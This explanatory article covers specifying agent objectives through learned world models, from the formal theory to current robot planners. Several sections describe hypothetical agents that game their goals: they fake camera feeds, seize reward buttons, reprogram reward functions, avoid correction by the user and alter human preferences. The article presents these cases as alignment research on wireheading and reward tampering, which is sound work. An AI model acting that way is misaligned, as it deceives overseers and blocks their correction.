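# Specifying an AI agent's objective through a learned world model

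## World models, planners and objectives

A world model is a learned model that infers the state of an environment from observations and predicts how that state changes, usually given an agent's actions. Robots and game-playing programs use such models to plan. The agent tries out actions inside the model and carries out those whose predicted result scores best. Specifying an objective through a world model means defining that score in terms of the model's own variables. A goal such as "the room is warm" then refers to whatever in the model represents the room's temperature, and through that to the actual room.

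Specifying an agent's objective through a learned world model attracts researchers because an accurate model must already represent many things people care about, including some that no sensor measures. There is no general method for doing this yet. The variables a model learns are mostly unlabeled, and even an accurate prediction doesn't determine which outcome the agent should prefer.

The idea of a world model goes back at least to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry working models of the physical world in their minds. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, found no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, listed video generators, learned simulators and even action policies among the things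 called world models. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) makes a distinction that matters for objectives, between a world model, which learns how states follow from earlier states and actions, and an agent, which selects actions given a task objective.

### The parts of a model-based agent

The world state s is how the environment actually is at a given moment, including what no sensor detects. The agent receives an observation o, the data from its sensors, which depends on s but may reveal little of it. When the agent takes an action a, the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). For an agent that heats a room, s includes the air temperature, the temperature of the walls and whether a window is open, while o might be a single thermometer reading.

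The agent never has direct access to the world state s, so it works with a latent state z, the full set of quantities the model infers at one time. An encoder maps the history of observations and actions to z, and a dynamics model p(z′ | z, a) predicts the next latent state. Zhu warns against confusing z with s, because the agent constructs z, which need not correspond one-to-one with the environment's state. In his degenerate example, an encoder maps every history to the same constant, so the next latent state is perfectly predictable but carries no information about the environment.

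How much information a latent state must hold depends on what the agent will do with it. The ideal is an exact belief state, which assigns a probability to every possible world state given the history so far. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) restates the standard result that an agent with an exact belief state and known transition, observation and reward models can compute optimal values for any reward defined on the hidden state. This guarantee does not extend to a latent state that only predicts observations well, because it can omit distinctions that the reward depends on. For example, a model that forecasts thermometer readings to a tenth of a degree may not represent whether anyone is in the room, if occupancy does not affect the readings. A designer could not then use that model's variables to specify the objective "heat the room only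 when someone is in it".

Two parts remain. A utility function U gives each outcome a number, higher for better (engineers often use a cost, which is the same thing with the sign reversed). A planner searches for the actions whose predicted outcomes score well. Starting from the current latent state z₀ and looking k steps ahead, it solves

best plan = argmax over (a₀, …, aₖ₋₁) of E[ U(z₁) + U(z₂) + … + U(zₖ) ],

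where the dynamics model generates each latent state from the one before and the action taken there, and E is the average over the model's uncertainty. Many agents carry out only the first action, take a new observation and plan again, which keeps prediction errors from piling up.

Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critiques of World Models*, write the same rule with discount weights and an estimate of the value of everything beyond the last step. In their account, an external function judges outcomes, such as a critic that compares the result with a given goal. Zhu's formulation likewise has a reward for each task. He says in a footnote that he assumes the reward is given and that designing one is an engineering problem in its own right.

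### One model, two objectives

Take a room at 20 °C with 10 °C outside. In each period the room loses a tenth of its difference from the outdoor temperature, and the heater, if on, adds 3 degrees. The agent has learned this rule, so that its model predicts

T′ = T + 3a − 0.1(T − 10), with a = 1 for heater on and a = 0 for off.

Let U be the negative of the distance from 21 °C, summed over two periods. A second agent has the same model and planner, but its utility function is −U.

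| Plan | Predicted temperatures (°C) | Score under U | Score under −U |
|---|---|---|---|
| on, on | 22.0, 23.8 | −3.8 | 3.8 |
| on, off | 22.0, 20.8 | −1.2 | 1.2 |
| off, on | 19.0, 21.1 | −2.1 | 2.1 |
| off, off | 19.0, 18.1 | −4.9 | 4.9 |

The first agent switches the heater on and then off, keeping the room near 21 °C. The second leaves the heater off and lets the room go cold. If it planned over four or more periods, the second agent would instead run the heater continuously, because the room settles at 40 °C with the heater always on, and 40 °C is further from 21 °C than 10 °C is. Both agents use the same predicted temperatures, so if the real room differs from those predictions by 0.3 degrees on average, both have a prediction error of 0.3 degrees.

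Training a world model on prediction constrains an agent's beliefs but not its objective. A standard method adjusts the model's parameters to maximise log p(o′ | h, a), the log-probability of the next observation given the history h and the action a, over a body of recorded interactions. This expression does not include U, so more data or a larger network will reduce the prediction error but will not determine whether the agent's objective is U or −U.

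An agent's objective can also shape its world model. The objective determines where the agent goes and therefore which data it collects, and *Agentic World Modeling* notes that such experience improves a model in the regions that matter for decisions. Some designers train the model itself on rewards or values as well. They do so because one-step prediction error, according to *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026), is often uncorrelated with how well the agent performs at control. A model trained this way contains some information about an objective, but only because a person chose the reward first.

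An agent can predict a state accurately and still misjudge how far that state meets the goal. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) treats predicting a state and scoring it against the goal as separate problems, and reports that the error of reward models trained on labelled examples rose by 138% in unfamiliar domains.

### Representing a preference, reporting it and pursuing it

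Much of the hope that world models can help with alignment comes from people being part of the world these models predict. Suppose a tenant lives in the heated room. She likes it at 21 °C, opens the window above 23 and complains below 19. A model that predicts the room well over a whole day will probably need some variable that represents her preference, since her preference explains when she opens the window.

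To pursue what she wants, an agent needs a utility function that reads the preference variable and gives higher scores to outcomes closer to her preference. An agent with the reversed utility function reads the same variable, because keeping someone uncomfortable also requires knowing what makes her comfortable. A more accurate representation of her preference therefore makes both agents more effective.

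Reporting the preference is different from representing it or acting on it. The sentence "the tenant prefers 21 °C" is an output, selected by the same process as the agent's other outputs. An agent trained to answer questions correctly may produce it even if its planner makes no use of the preference. A planner with the reversed utility function might also produce it, or might give a false figure if its model predicts that doing so will keep the tenant away from the dial. A correct answer is therefore decent evidence that the agent represents the preference, but weak evidence that it acts on it.

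In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) provide an experimental counterpart, using toy physics instead of human wishes. They studied agents that have no explicit world model and learn only Q-values, which are estimates of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. Their method, P-learning, recovers the world model implicit in an agent's Q-values, policy and rewards by searching for the transition probabilities that make the three consistent. They applied it to two agents in MountainCar, a simulation in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. One agent had trained on four goals about position, the other on four goals about velocity. The two recovered models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics, so someone who had only those models could hardly have told which agent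 had which objective.

The same team trained an agent to move the tip of a two-jointed arm to four positions, extracted its implicit model, and then trained new policies entirely inside that model. Those policies were close to optimal at reaching a chosen angular velocity. The original agent had learned what this task requires without ever having velocity as an objective. The experiments used small simulated worlds with a handful of variables, and P-learning needs access to the agent's Q-values and reward functions, so the result may not carry over to large systems.

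### What capable agents must have learned

An agent may contain a usable world model even if its designer did not build one in. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an outsider can extract this model from the agent's choices alone.

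The proof makes assumptions about the environment and the agent's behaviour, but none about how the agent was built. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities stay fixed over time, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent observes the full state and follows a deterministic policy, a rule that takes the history and a goal and returns an action. A basic goal is a set of states (or state-action pairs) to reach now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be combined into sequences, where the depth n is the number of sub-goals, and into alternatives, where reaching either one is enough. Finally, the agent must be competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest achievable, where δ is its failure rate.

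For a transition of true probability P, the policy then fixes an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

When P is 0.5 and the failure rate is 10%, the bound is about 0.24 for goals of depth 11 and 0.07 for goals of depth 101. It approaches zero as depth increases, even for an agent that fails often.

The experimenter extracts the model by offering the agent a choice of bets. Suppose a faulty heater warms a cold room on seven tries in ten. The experimenter gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press the left button first and then have the heater work at most k times in ten tries, or press the right button first and then have it work more than k times. The agent's first press shows which outcome it treats as more likely. An optimal agent presses right for every k up to 6 and left from 7 onward, so the experimenter can estimate the heater's success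 rate at about 0.7. Repeating this for each transition recovers the whole model.

Richens and colleagues show that the theorem does not apply to agents with a one-step horizon. If every goal must be met immediately after the first action, an agent can be optimal with a policy that contains no information about the transition probabilities.

The result completes a set of three inferences, each of which derives a world model, a goal or a policy from the other two. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of goals from behaviour, derives a goal from a policy and a model. The theorem derives a model from a policy and the goals it serves. A model alone gives no goal. For example, an agent that meets the theorem's premises must be good at bringing the room to 21 °C on request and equally good at driving it away from 21 °C. The same model underlies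 both abilities, so it cannot contain a preference between them. Richens and colleagues also claim only that the policy contains a model, and do not prove that the agent plans with it.

Most criticism has targeted the competence assumption. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that no imperfect agent with a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state can keep its failure rate below a fixed bound on goals of every depth. They propose certifying an agent's model one transition at a time, using only goals that depend on that transition. However, their algorithm requires a reference value for the transition's probability, so it can only check an agent against dynamics that are already known.

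The original proof also requires less than its statement assumes, since it uses only a small family of n composite goals. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered models with low average error from agents that failed completely on some goals. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) criticizes the class of goals as unnatural and instead studies policies that are optimal for a single reward. Such a policy contains only partial information about the world. This seems the more serious restriction in practice, because the implicit model of an agent built for one job may not cover the variables a later objective would need.

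Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions. The theorem still holds, with a somewhat looser bound and a failure rate below one half, for agents that randomise and for agents that see only part of the state. It holds even in an environment where every state produces the same observation, because the goals still concern the true states. The agent must know the odds to choose the better bet, although it may never find out whether it won. If the goals concern observations instead, the conclusion fails, and an agent in that same environment can be optimal while knowing nothing about the underlying states. Cifuentes leaves open which parts of the world an agent with goals of that kind would have to learn.

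## Goals about sensations, goals about reward and goals about the world

In Cifuentes's proof, what an agent must have learned depends on whether its goals concern true states or observations. This distinction also affects how an agent uses an accurate model. An objective can score the reward signal the agent receives, a function of its sensor readings, or the world state its model infers. A goal about the world state itself is called an environmental goal.

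Let h be the agent's history so far and π a plan, and suppose that only the outcome at the end of the plan counts. The expected value of the plan is then

- for a goal about reward: V(π) = Σᵣ P(r | h, π) · r
- for a goal about observations: V(π) = Σₒ P(o | h, π) · g(o)
- for a goal about the world: V(π) = Σₛ P(s | h, π) · U(s)

Here r is the number received on the reward channel, g scores observations, and U scores world states. The same world model can supply the probabilities for all three.

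### An apricot on a plate

Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, describes an agent whose designer wants it to put one apricot on a plate. The agent receives video of the room, and a person presses a reward button whenever she sees an apricot on the plate. If placing a real apricot is the only way to obtain the reward, an agent that pursues reward will do what the designer wants. A more capable agent might instead make fake apricots that fool the observer, take control of the button, change how a button press reaches it, or take over the reward channel directly.

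Suppose that when the agent tries to place a real apricot on the plate, it succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise leaves the plate empty. It can also play a recording of an apricot into its own camera feed, which works 99% of the time, or push the observer aside and press the button, which works 95% of the time. The observer looks at the plate, not the video. Each goal gives 1 for success and 0 for failure.

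| Plan | Goal about reward | Goal about the camera image | Goal about the plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a real apricot | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fake the camera feed | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Press the button | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

An agent with a goal about the camera image fakes the feed, because faking it scores 0.99 and placing the real apricot scores 0.60. An agent with a goal about the plate places the real apricot, because that scores 0.60 and faking the feed scores 0. The second agent knows as well as the first that the fake would produce a convincing picture, but the picture does not affect its score.

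The first row is the same for all three goals, so a weaker agent that could only place apricots would behave identically under each. No test of its behavior would show which goal it had. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* therefore asks whether a system can keep getting better at making a sandwich as it grows more capable, without reaching a point where it does better by seizing the reward button.

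Arbital proposes an experiment, which it describes as untested. The environment has n hidden variables, and the intended goal is the first, E₁. During training, the designers restrict the agent's actions to a narrow range in which the reward always equals E₁. They then widen the range, adding actions that produce reward more easily without affecting E₁. A successful training method would yield an agent that uses the new actions to increase E₁. Switching off learning would not count as success, nor would relying on a sensor that the agent can never interfere with.

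### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau formalised the faked camera feed in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They modelled their agents on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. Each action has two parts. One acts on the environment as usual, and the other is a program d that runs in a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent's sensors. If the environment sends observation oₑ, the agent receives d(oₑ).

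An agent that maximises reward can program the box to output the maximum reward of 1. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Its expected reward is at least P if it uses the box and at most P · r̄ + (1 − P) if it doesn't. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. For r̄ = 0.6 this threshold is about 0.71, and an agent that explores enough to discover the box will pass it.

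Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has a goal defined on observations, and its utility halves with each step of delay. If the shortest convincing sequence of fake observations takes one step and real success takes four, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 1/8. An agent rewarded for predicting its inputs also uses the box, to replace them with predictable ones. Only a knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to keep using the box, because it learns nothing about the environment from the output of its own program.

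Ring and Orseau acknowledge that these are arguments more than complete proofs. The box is also unrealistically convenient, since real tampering takes effort and may fail. An agent that blinds itself loses information it may need, although a reward maximiser avoids this by altering only the reward. Few designers want an agent whose only aim is to be surprised, so the exception offers them little help.

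### Scoring plans with the current utility function

One response is to have the agent apply a utility function to possible futures when it plans, instead of predicting what reward it will receive in them. Dewey (2011) proposed this in *Learning What to Value* and called such agents observation-utility maximisers. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difference by imagining a box inside the agent that issues rewards. An agent that aims for high output from the box has a reason to reprogram the box. If the agent instead uses the current box to score the predicted results of each plan, a plan to reprogram the box scores badly because it leaves the original task undone.

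The designer doesn't have to fix the utility function in advance. Dewey's agent can hold several candidate functions, weight each by its probability given the evidence, and average the scores they assign to a possible future.

Evaluating plans before acting protects the evaluator from tampering, which removes the incentive to press the button in the apricot example. It does not by itself prevent the fake video, because the evaluator's inputs can still be faked. If the current utility function scores camera images, it will give a predicted image of an apricot full marks whether or not the apricot is real, so the plan still scores 0.99.

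Demski and Garrabrant describe a further problem for an agent that learns its utility function from people. Even if the agent correctly locates value in human preferences, it may find them easier to change than to satisfy, for instance with a drug that makes people want only more of it. They say the task is to create "stable pointers" to what people value. A pointer specifies the thing a goal is meant to be about, and a stable one would do so without giving the agent a reason to tamper with that thing.

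### Computing utility from the model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, addressed the faked inputs. His agent first learns a model q of the environment from its actions and observations, and then computes utility from the model's internal states:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Here z ranges over the possible sequences of internal states, and each contributes in proportion to its probability given the history. If the agent assigns a 60% probability to the plate holding an apricot, a utility of 1 for an apricot contributes 0.6.

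In one of Hibbard's examples, a hidden switch keeps its position for four steps and then resets at random. The agent scores a point whenever its previous action matches the switch's current position. It sees the switch through a single sensor, whose reading it can overwrite. By watching the sensor, it can predict the switch with certainty on three steps out of four and guess on the fourth, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875 points per step. If it keeps overwriting the reading, it can only guess the switch's position and averages 0.5, so it leaves the sensor alone. If the goal were instead to match the sensor reading, the agent would do better by overwriting it, because it could then make the reading match every time.

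An agent whose goal is about the world benefits from accurate observations because they improve its estimate of what it cares about. Hibbard notes that this incentive disappears in a fully deterministic environment once the agent has learned an accurate model, since it no longer needs to observe. Even then, the goal gives the agent no reason to deceive itself.

Formally, Hibbard's utility is still a function of the agent's history, because the model has nothing else from which to estimate the state. Unlike a goal about camera images, it takes account of the agent's actions, which are part of that history. If the history includes the agent plugging a recording into the camera, the model will not treat the next image as evidence of an apricot. The agent may still be fooled without choosing to be, if someone else secretly makes the switch.

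Hibbard showed this for two small examples and did not prove it for a general class of agents. He also had to assume that algorithms are available to match the goal to the model. The agent learns the model only after its designer has written the utility function, so the function must begin as a description to match against whatever the agent learns. His examples use descriptions such as "the environment variable that is observed", which fit exactly one variable. For a realistic goal he suggests "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", which requires finding both John Smith and his health in the model, where the description may match nothing or several things.

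*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends the approach against the complaint that it needs an accurate model. It argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler ways to fail, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. This is a fair answer to worries about false beliefs, but it doesn't address cases where the model is accurate and the description of the objective picks out the wrong part of it. *Universal agents and utility functions* says that describing the valued patterns in the environment is strictly harder than specifying rewards.

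### Reward tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) brought these ideas into one framework. It distinguishes reward function tampering, where the agent changes the rule that computes its reward, from input tampering, where the agent changes the information that the rule receives. Pressing the button is roughly the first kind, and faking the feed is roughly the second.

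Their method uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with arrows from causes to effects and special nodes for the agent's decisions and its objective. Influencing a variable can help the agent get more reward only if the variable lies on a directed path from a decision to the objective. Such a path makes an incentive possible but not certain, and without the path the agent has no incentive to influence the variable, however capable it becomes.

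In their running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly favors rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake, and stepping on certain tiles lets the agent change the function itself. Everitt and colleagues compare three agents:

- A standard reward maximiser sets the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects both.
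- An agent that scores plans with its current function, and takes into account that its function may change later, avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks.
- An agent that also uses its current function, but plans as if that function would stay in force, neither avoids the user nor changes the tiles. It ends up collecting diamonds.

The rock collector shows a drawback of Dewey's approach. An agent that judges the future by its present goal may protect that goal from correction, even when the goal is wrong. Planning as if the reward function will never change removes this incentive, provided that the function influences the world only through the agent's actions and that rewards depend on states, not on the function's own settings. However, the agent will also not protect its reward function from accidents.

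To counter input tampering, Everitt and colleagues adopt Hibbard's idea and compute reward from the agent's belief state. In another version of the grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds onto its camera lens. A reward function that reads the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds really are gives no credit for the pictures. This works if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly, if the beliefs represent progress on the task, and if at least some observations reveal that progress. The agent must also have no incentive to alter its predictive model. (What happens when further learning alters the model is a separate problem.)

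They also prove that a suitable reward function over histories exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. Their proof uses a function that rewards the agent only while it follows that policy. As they point out, a designer who knew the policy could just program it in.

Under the stated assumptions, an agent that uses belief-based reward and plans as if its current reward function will persist has neither kind of tampering incentive. This is probably the clearest positive result on the subject. However, it concerns what an agent will do with a good reward function, and Everitt and colleagues say that specifying one remains an open problem.

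### Why feedback through sensors leaves the goal open

A designer who cannot write down U might hope to train it from situations labelled as successes or failures. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues consider a system that learns to put food in a room, with training data from a camera, a scale and a person with a button. They argue that such data suggest the goal without precisely specifying it. The same argument applies to the apricot.

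1. A label depends on the world only through what some set of sensors registers, including the observer's eyes.
2. Two world states can produce identical readings on all those sensors although only one contains a real apricot. In the other, the plate holds a good wax copy.
3. The two states therefore receive the same label.
4. "There is an apricot on the plate" and "the sensors read as they would with an apricot on the plate" predict the same labels wherever the sensors are accurate. Where the sensors are fooled, the labels follow the readings.
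5. The sensory stand-in thus fits the labels at least as well as the intended goal, so fit to the data cannot favor the intended goal.

Better labels can rule out some stand-ins. If the observer put the wax copy there herself, she will label it a failure even though it looks perfect on camera. That label counts against "the camera shows an apricot" but not against "the observer believes there is an apricot". In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) similarly argue that an agent that receives a large reward for something satisfactory may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied people, and that no observation can refute this.

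Bayes' rule shows what else could settle the question:

P(stand-in | data) / P(intended | data) = [P(data | stand-in) / P(data | intended)] × [P(stand-in) / P(intended)]

The first factor on the right measures fit and the second is the prior. Suppose both hypotheses allow for a 1% rate of random labelling errors, and that wax apricots fooled the observer three times in a thousand examples. Each of those three labels has probability 0.99 under the stand-in and 0.01 under the intended goal, so together they multiply the odds in favor of the stand-in by 99³, or about 970,000. Without any such mistakes, the first factor is 1 and the odds depend only on the prior.

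The intended goal could do better if the learner knew how labels go wrong and could treat the three wax apricots as predictable mistakes. But this requires a model of how labels depend on the true goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent cannot learn that model from its data alone, because it never observes the true goal. The designer has to supply the model. Taylor and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Dewey's and Hibbard's frameworks, which need a format for world states, a prior over utility functions, and a model relating utility functions to observations. They regard all three as unsolved.

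The argument does not show that a trained agent will pursue the stand-in. Training with rewards adjusts an agent's behavior, but the resulting agent need not represent reward, or plan to maximise it. De Font Reaulx defends a view on which reward signals are evidence about a latent quantity, which is the agent's real target. An agent built this way has no inherent reason to seize the button, because reward it triggers by pressing the button itself is not evidence about that quantity. The agent still needs the right account of what reward is evidence for.

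### Attempts to narrow the choice

Adding sensors makes deception harder. If an agent must fool each sensor separately and succeeds 80% of the time with each, its chance of fooling three is 51%. Placing a real apricot, with a 60% chance of success, is then the better plan even for an agent with a goal about observations. If the agent's success rate per sensor rises to 99%, the designer needs 51 sensors to get the same result. A delusion box that intercepts every input at once defeats any number of sensors. More sensors are therefore a sensible precaution with an agent of limited ability, but Taylor and colleagues doubt that the strategy will scale to highly capable agents.

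A designer can also train the agent not to tamper. Arbital suggests repeatedly giving the agent more possible actions while an extra signal marks each new way of faking success, then removing the signal to see whether what the agent learned generalises. In a comment there, Yudkowsky says this is easier to try than identifying the hidden cause of the sense data, but worries that the agent may learn only to avoid its own interference. If somebody else tampered with the button, he would have more confidence in an agent whose goal was the apricot.

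Simplicity is a more promising way to break the tie. If the model describes the world in terms of objects, "an apricot is on the plate" may be a much shorter description than one that mentions cameras, light and the observer's judgment. Under a prior that halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit of length, a 20-bit advantage would roughly offset the evidence from the three mislabelled wax apricots. But description length depends on the model's variables, and in a model built from pixels, the sensory description may be shorter. Taylor and colleagues assume that a learned state has very many dimensions and see no guarantee that the correct utility function is a simple function of it.

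They sketch a way to find a better representation. A person puts a sandwich in the room while the system watches, and the designer records the state G that the model infers. The system then learns a function φ that compresses each state S into a few numbers, and scores states by their closeness to the example:

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖²

φ has to separate real sandwiches from fakes. Taylor and colleagues propose choosing φ so that it helps predict future observations under many possible actions. A printed picture of a sandwich looks real from one angle, but moving the camera would reveal that it is fake, so φ should place it far from G. A complete virtual reality is harder to exclude, because every future observation inside it could match those of a room with a real sandwich.

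For that case, they suggest that φ should change only slowly. Just before the system enters the virtual world, it can still find out that there is no sandwich, so φ is far from φ(G). If φ can change only slowly, it must still be far from φ(G) just afterwards. But putting a real sandwich on the table also changes the predictions quickly. The limit would have to be loose enough to allow real success and tight enough to block virtual success, and a gradual deception might stay within it. Taylor and colleagues present the idea as worth exploring and say that it still needs to be formalised and tested.

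Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* examines what happens if the labels apply to states of the model instead of raw observations. The system learns its world model purely by prediction, and a separate classifier learns which model states count as, say, building a bridge. This is an improvement because the classifier can reject a new kind of fake on the grounds that the model contains no bridge.

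The labelling is also part of the modelled world, so the classifier could learn to identify "the physical situations that people labelled as bridge-building when training this system" instead of bridge-building itself. This hypothesis fits the labels perfectly, and negative examples cannot rule it out, because each new label also changes which situations it covers. Giving the classifier access to world states therefore doesn't ensure that it learns the intended function of those states.

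Demski suggests letting people judge the hypotheses directly, for example by classifying invented cases. One case could be a world in which someone builds a bridge and nobody labels anything. This is a success under the intended goal but not under the hypothesis about labelling. Demski and Garrabrant describe a related principle called decoupled feedback, in which information about a state's value comes from a different state, so that a corrupted state is not the source of feedback about itself. Invented cases work only if the system presents the contents of its model in a form people can understand, which Demski regards as a difficult problem in its own right.

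## How current planners take goals from a learned latent space

Some robots already plan much as Taylor and colleagues sketched in the sandwich case, by scoring states by how close they are to a recorded example. An engineer photographs the finished task, an encoder turns the photograph into a latent state, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted result is close to that state. Other planners predict a reward that someone has supplied, or convert a written instruction into latent states to aim for. In 2022, Yann LeCun proposed building a fixed cost function into the agent.

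| Objective | What the planner scores | Who supplies the goal, and in what form |
|---|---|---|
| Reward predictor | Predicted rewards, plus an estimate of later reward | An engineer writes a function that returns a number at every step |
| Goal image | Distance from the predicted latent state to the goal's | A person or a recorded run provides a picture of the finished task |
| Language target | Distance to latent states predicted from an instruction | A user writes a sentence, and captioned demonstrations determine what it means |
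| Built-in cost | A hard-wired cost, plus a learned estimate of later cost | The designer fixes the cost before the agent learns anything |

### Learning to predict a supplied reward

The Dreamer and TD-MPC families of agents learn from experience that includes a reward for every step as well as observations and actions. Their models predict both the next latent state and the reward. Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, describe how a TD-MPC agent scores a plan of H actions:

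score = Σₕ γʰ R(zₕ, aₕ) + γᴴ V(z_H), with h running from 0 to H − 1

R is the learned reward model, γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, and V is a critic that estimates the total reward after the plan ends. If a three-step plan has predicted rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the discount factor is 0.9, and the critic's estimate is 4, the plan's score is 0.2 + 0.45 + 0.73 + 2.92 = 4.3. About two thirds of that score comes from the critic.

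The critic learns from recorded pairs of successive states. For each pair, training moves its value estimate for the earlier state toward the reward received plus γ times its estimate for the later one. During planning, however, the critic evaluates imagined states, which may be unlike any in its training data. If it overestimates the value of one, the planner will favor plans that lead to that state.

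Boyalakuntla and colleagues reduce this risk by subtracting a penalty from the value estimate when several critics disagree. They replace V(z) with V(z) − η(u)·u, where u is the standard deviation of the critics' estimates and the multiplier η grows with u. With this and two other changes to training, the average return on a hard balancing task for a simulated humanoid rose from 98 to 387, against a benchmark target of 800, but on a hard sitting task it fell from 821 to 635. The results varied widely between training runs, and the three changes interacted differently on different tasks.

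Dreamer agents train a policy on imagined experience and then act on it without planning, as Sommer and Schilling (2026) note in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*. One version was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data. Even so, Barbeau, Roy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* that reward specification, not model capacity, limits such methods. In a simulator, an engineer can compute a reward from the exact position of every object, but those positions aren't given in a real workshop.

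Although the reward model resembles Hibbard's model-based utility function in taking latent states as input, it learns only to predict the supplied reward. The agent's goal is therefore still about reward, which gives the agent an incentive to tamper with that reward.

### Distance to a goal image

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, has an encoder that turns images into latent states and a predictor that forecasts the latent state of the next image without reconstructing its pixels. Training needs no rewards, and the goal is supplied only at planning time, as an image. These planners compare images by their latent states. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) explains that comparing them pixel by pixel works badly because large objects, such as the robot's own arm, dominate the result.

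*V-JEPA 2* (2025) presents a version from Meta that learned the effects of actions from less than 62 hours of unlabelled video of a robot arm. The planner works as follows:

1. It encodes the current camera image and the goal image with the same encoder. Call the goal's latent state z_g.
2. It samples several hundred candidate action sequences and predicts the latent state ẑ that each would lead to.
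3. It scores each candidate by U = −‖ẑ − z_g‖₁, the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding latent values, with the sign reversed.
4. It shifts its sampling toward the best candidates and repeats, for ten rounds in all.
5. It carries out the first action, takes a new image and starts again.

This way of sampling and narrowing is called the cross-entropy method. With 800 candidates per round, each action took 16 seconds to compute. The experimenters tested the system in two laboratories absent from its training data. The arm reached the pictured position in every trial. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and it picked up and placed the cup in 80% and the box in 65%.

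For picking and placing, the experimenters supplied three goal images: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination and the object in its final position. The planner worked toward each in turn, for a fixed 4, 10 and 4 steps. The experimenters had therefore worked out part of the plan themselves. They also tried several camera positions by hand before settling on one that worked.

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a predictor with 8 billion parameters, trained on data from 12 kinds of robot, and dropped the intermediate pictures. Given only a picture of the end result, the largest model succeeded in 67% of grasps, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place attempts. To make that picture, the experimenters first had to stage the end result by running a preset arm motion and placing the object by hand.

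*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller system that has become the usual test case for this kind of objective. It has 15 million parameters and learns its encoder and predictor together from pixels. Trained only to predict, the encoder could map every image to the same point, as in Zhu's degenerate example, so a second training term pushes the latent states to spread out in a Gaussian distribution. The planner minimises the squared Euclidean distance ‖ẑ − z_g‖² between the predicted latent state ẑ and the goal's latent state z_g.

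LeWorldModel beat two rival systems at pushing a block into a target position, but lost to both in TwoRoom, its simplest environment, where a dot must move between two rooms joined by a door. LeWorldModel reached about 87% of goals in this two-dimensional environment, while the rivals reached 97% and 100%. Maes and colleagues suggested that a 192-dimensional Gaussian distribution fits a two-dimensional world poorly, but later experiments pointed to the planner's cost function instead.

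### Turning an instruction into target states

Barbeau and colleagues wanted users to state goals in words without losing the precision of a target in latent space. Their system, LAGO, uses a single predictor both to predict the next latent state from an action and to predict a later one from an instruction and a number ρ between 0 and 1. The later state is the latent state of the scene once the agent has covered the fraction ρ of the way from its present state to completing the instruction.

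The second ability comes from 10,000 expert demonstrations, each with a written instruction. Training picks a frame j from a demonstration of G frames, and then a later frame k, and sets

ρ = (k − j) / (G − 1 − j).

In a demonstration of 41 frames, a jump from frame 0 to frame 10 goes a quarter of the way through, so ρ = 0.25. The predictor takes the latent state at frame j, the instruction and ρ, and learns to output the latent state at frame k. It is not given the demonstrator's actions. It learns what actions do from separate recordings, mostly of random movement.

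At planning time, LAGO predicts five subgoals g₁ to g₅, with ρ from 0.2 to 1. The planner then minimises

J = Σₖ λᵏ · softminₕ d(ẑₕ, gₖ), where softminₕ dₕ = −τ log Σₕ exp(−dₕ/τ).

Here d is the mean squared difference between two latent states, h indexes the steps of the plan, and λ, which is at most 1, can give later subgoals less weight. When τ is small, the soft minimum is almost the smallest distance. With τ = 0.01 and distances of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, it is 0.1. A plan therefore scores well if it passes near each subgoal at some point, whatever route it takes between them. LAGO predicts the subgoals again at every planning step.

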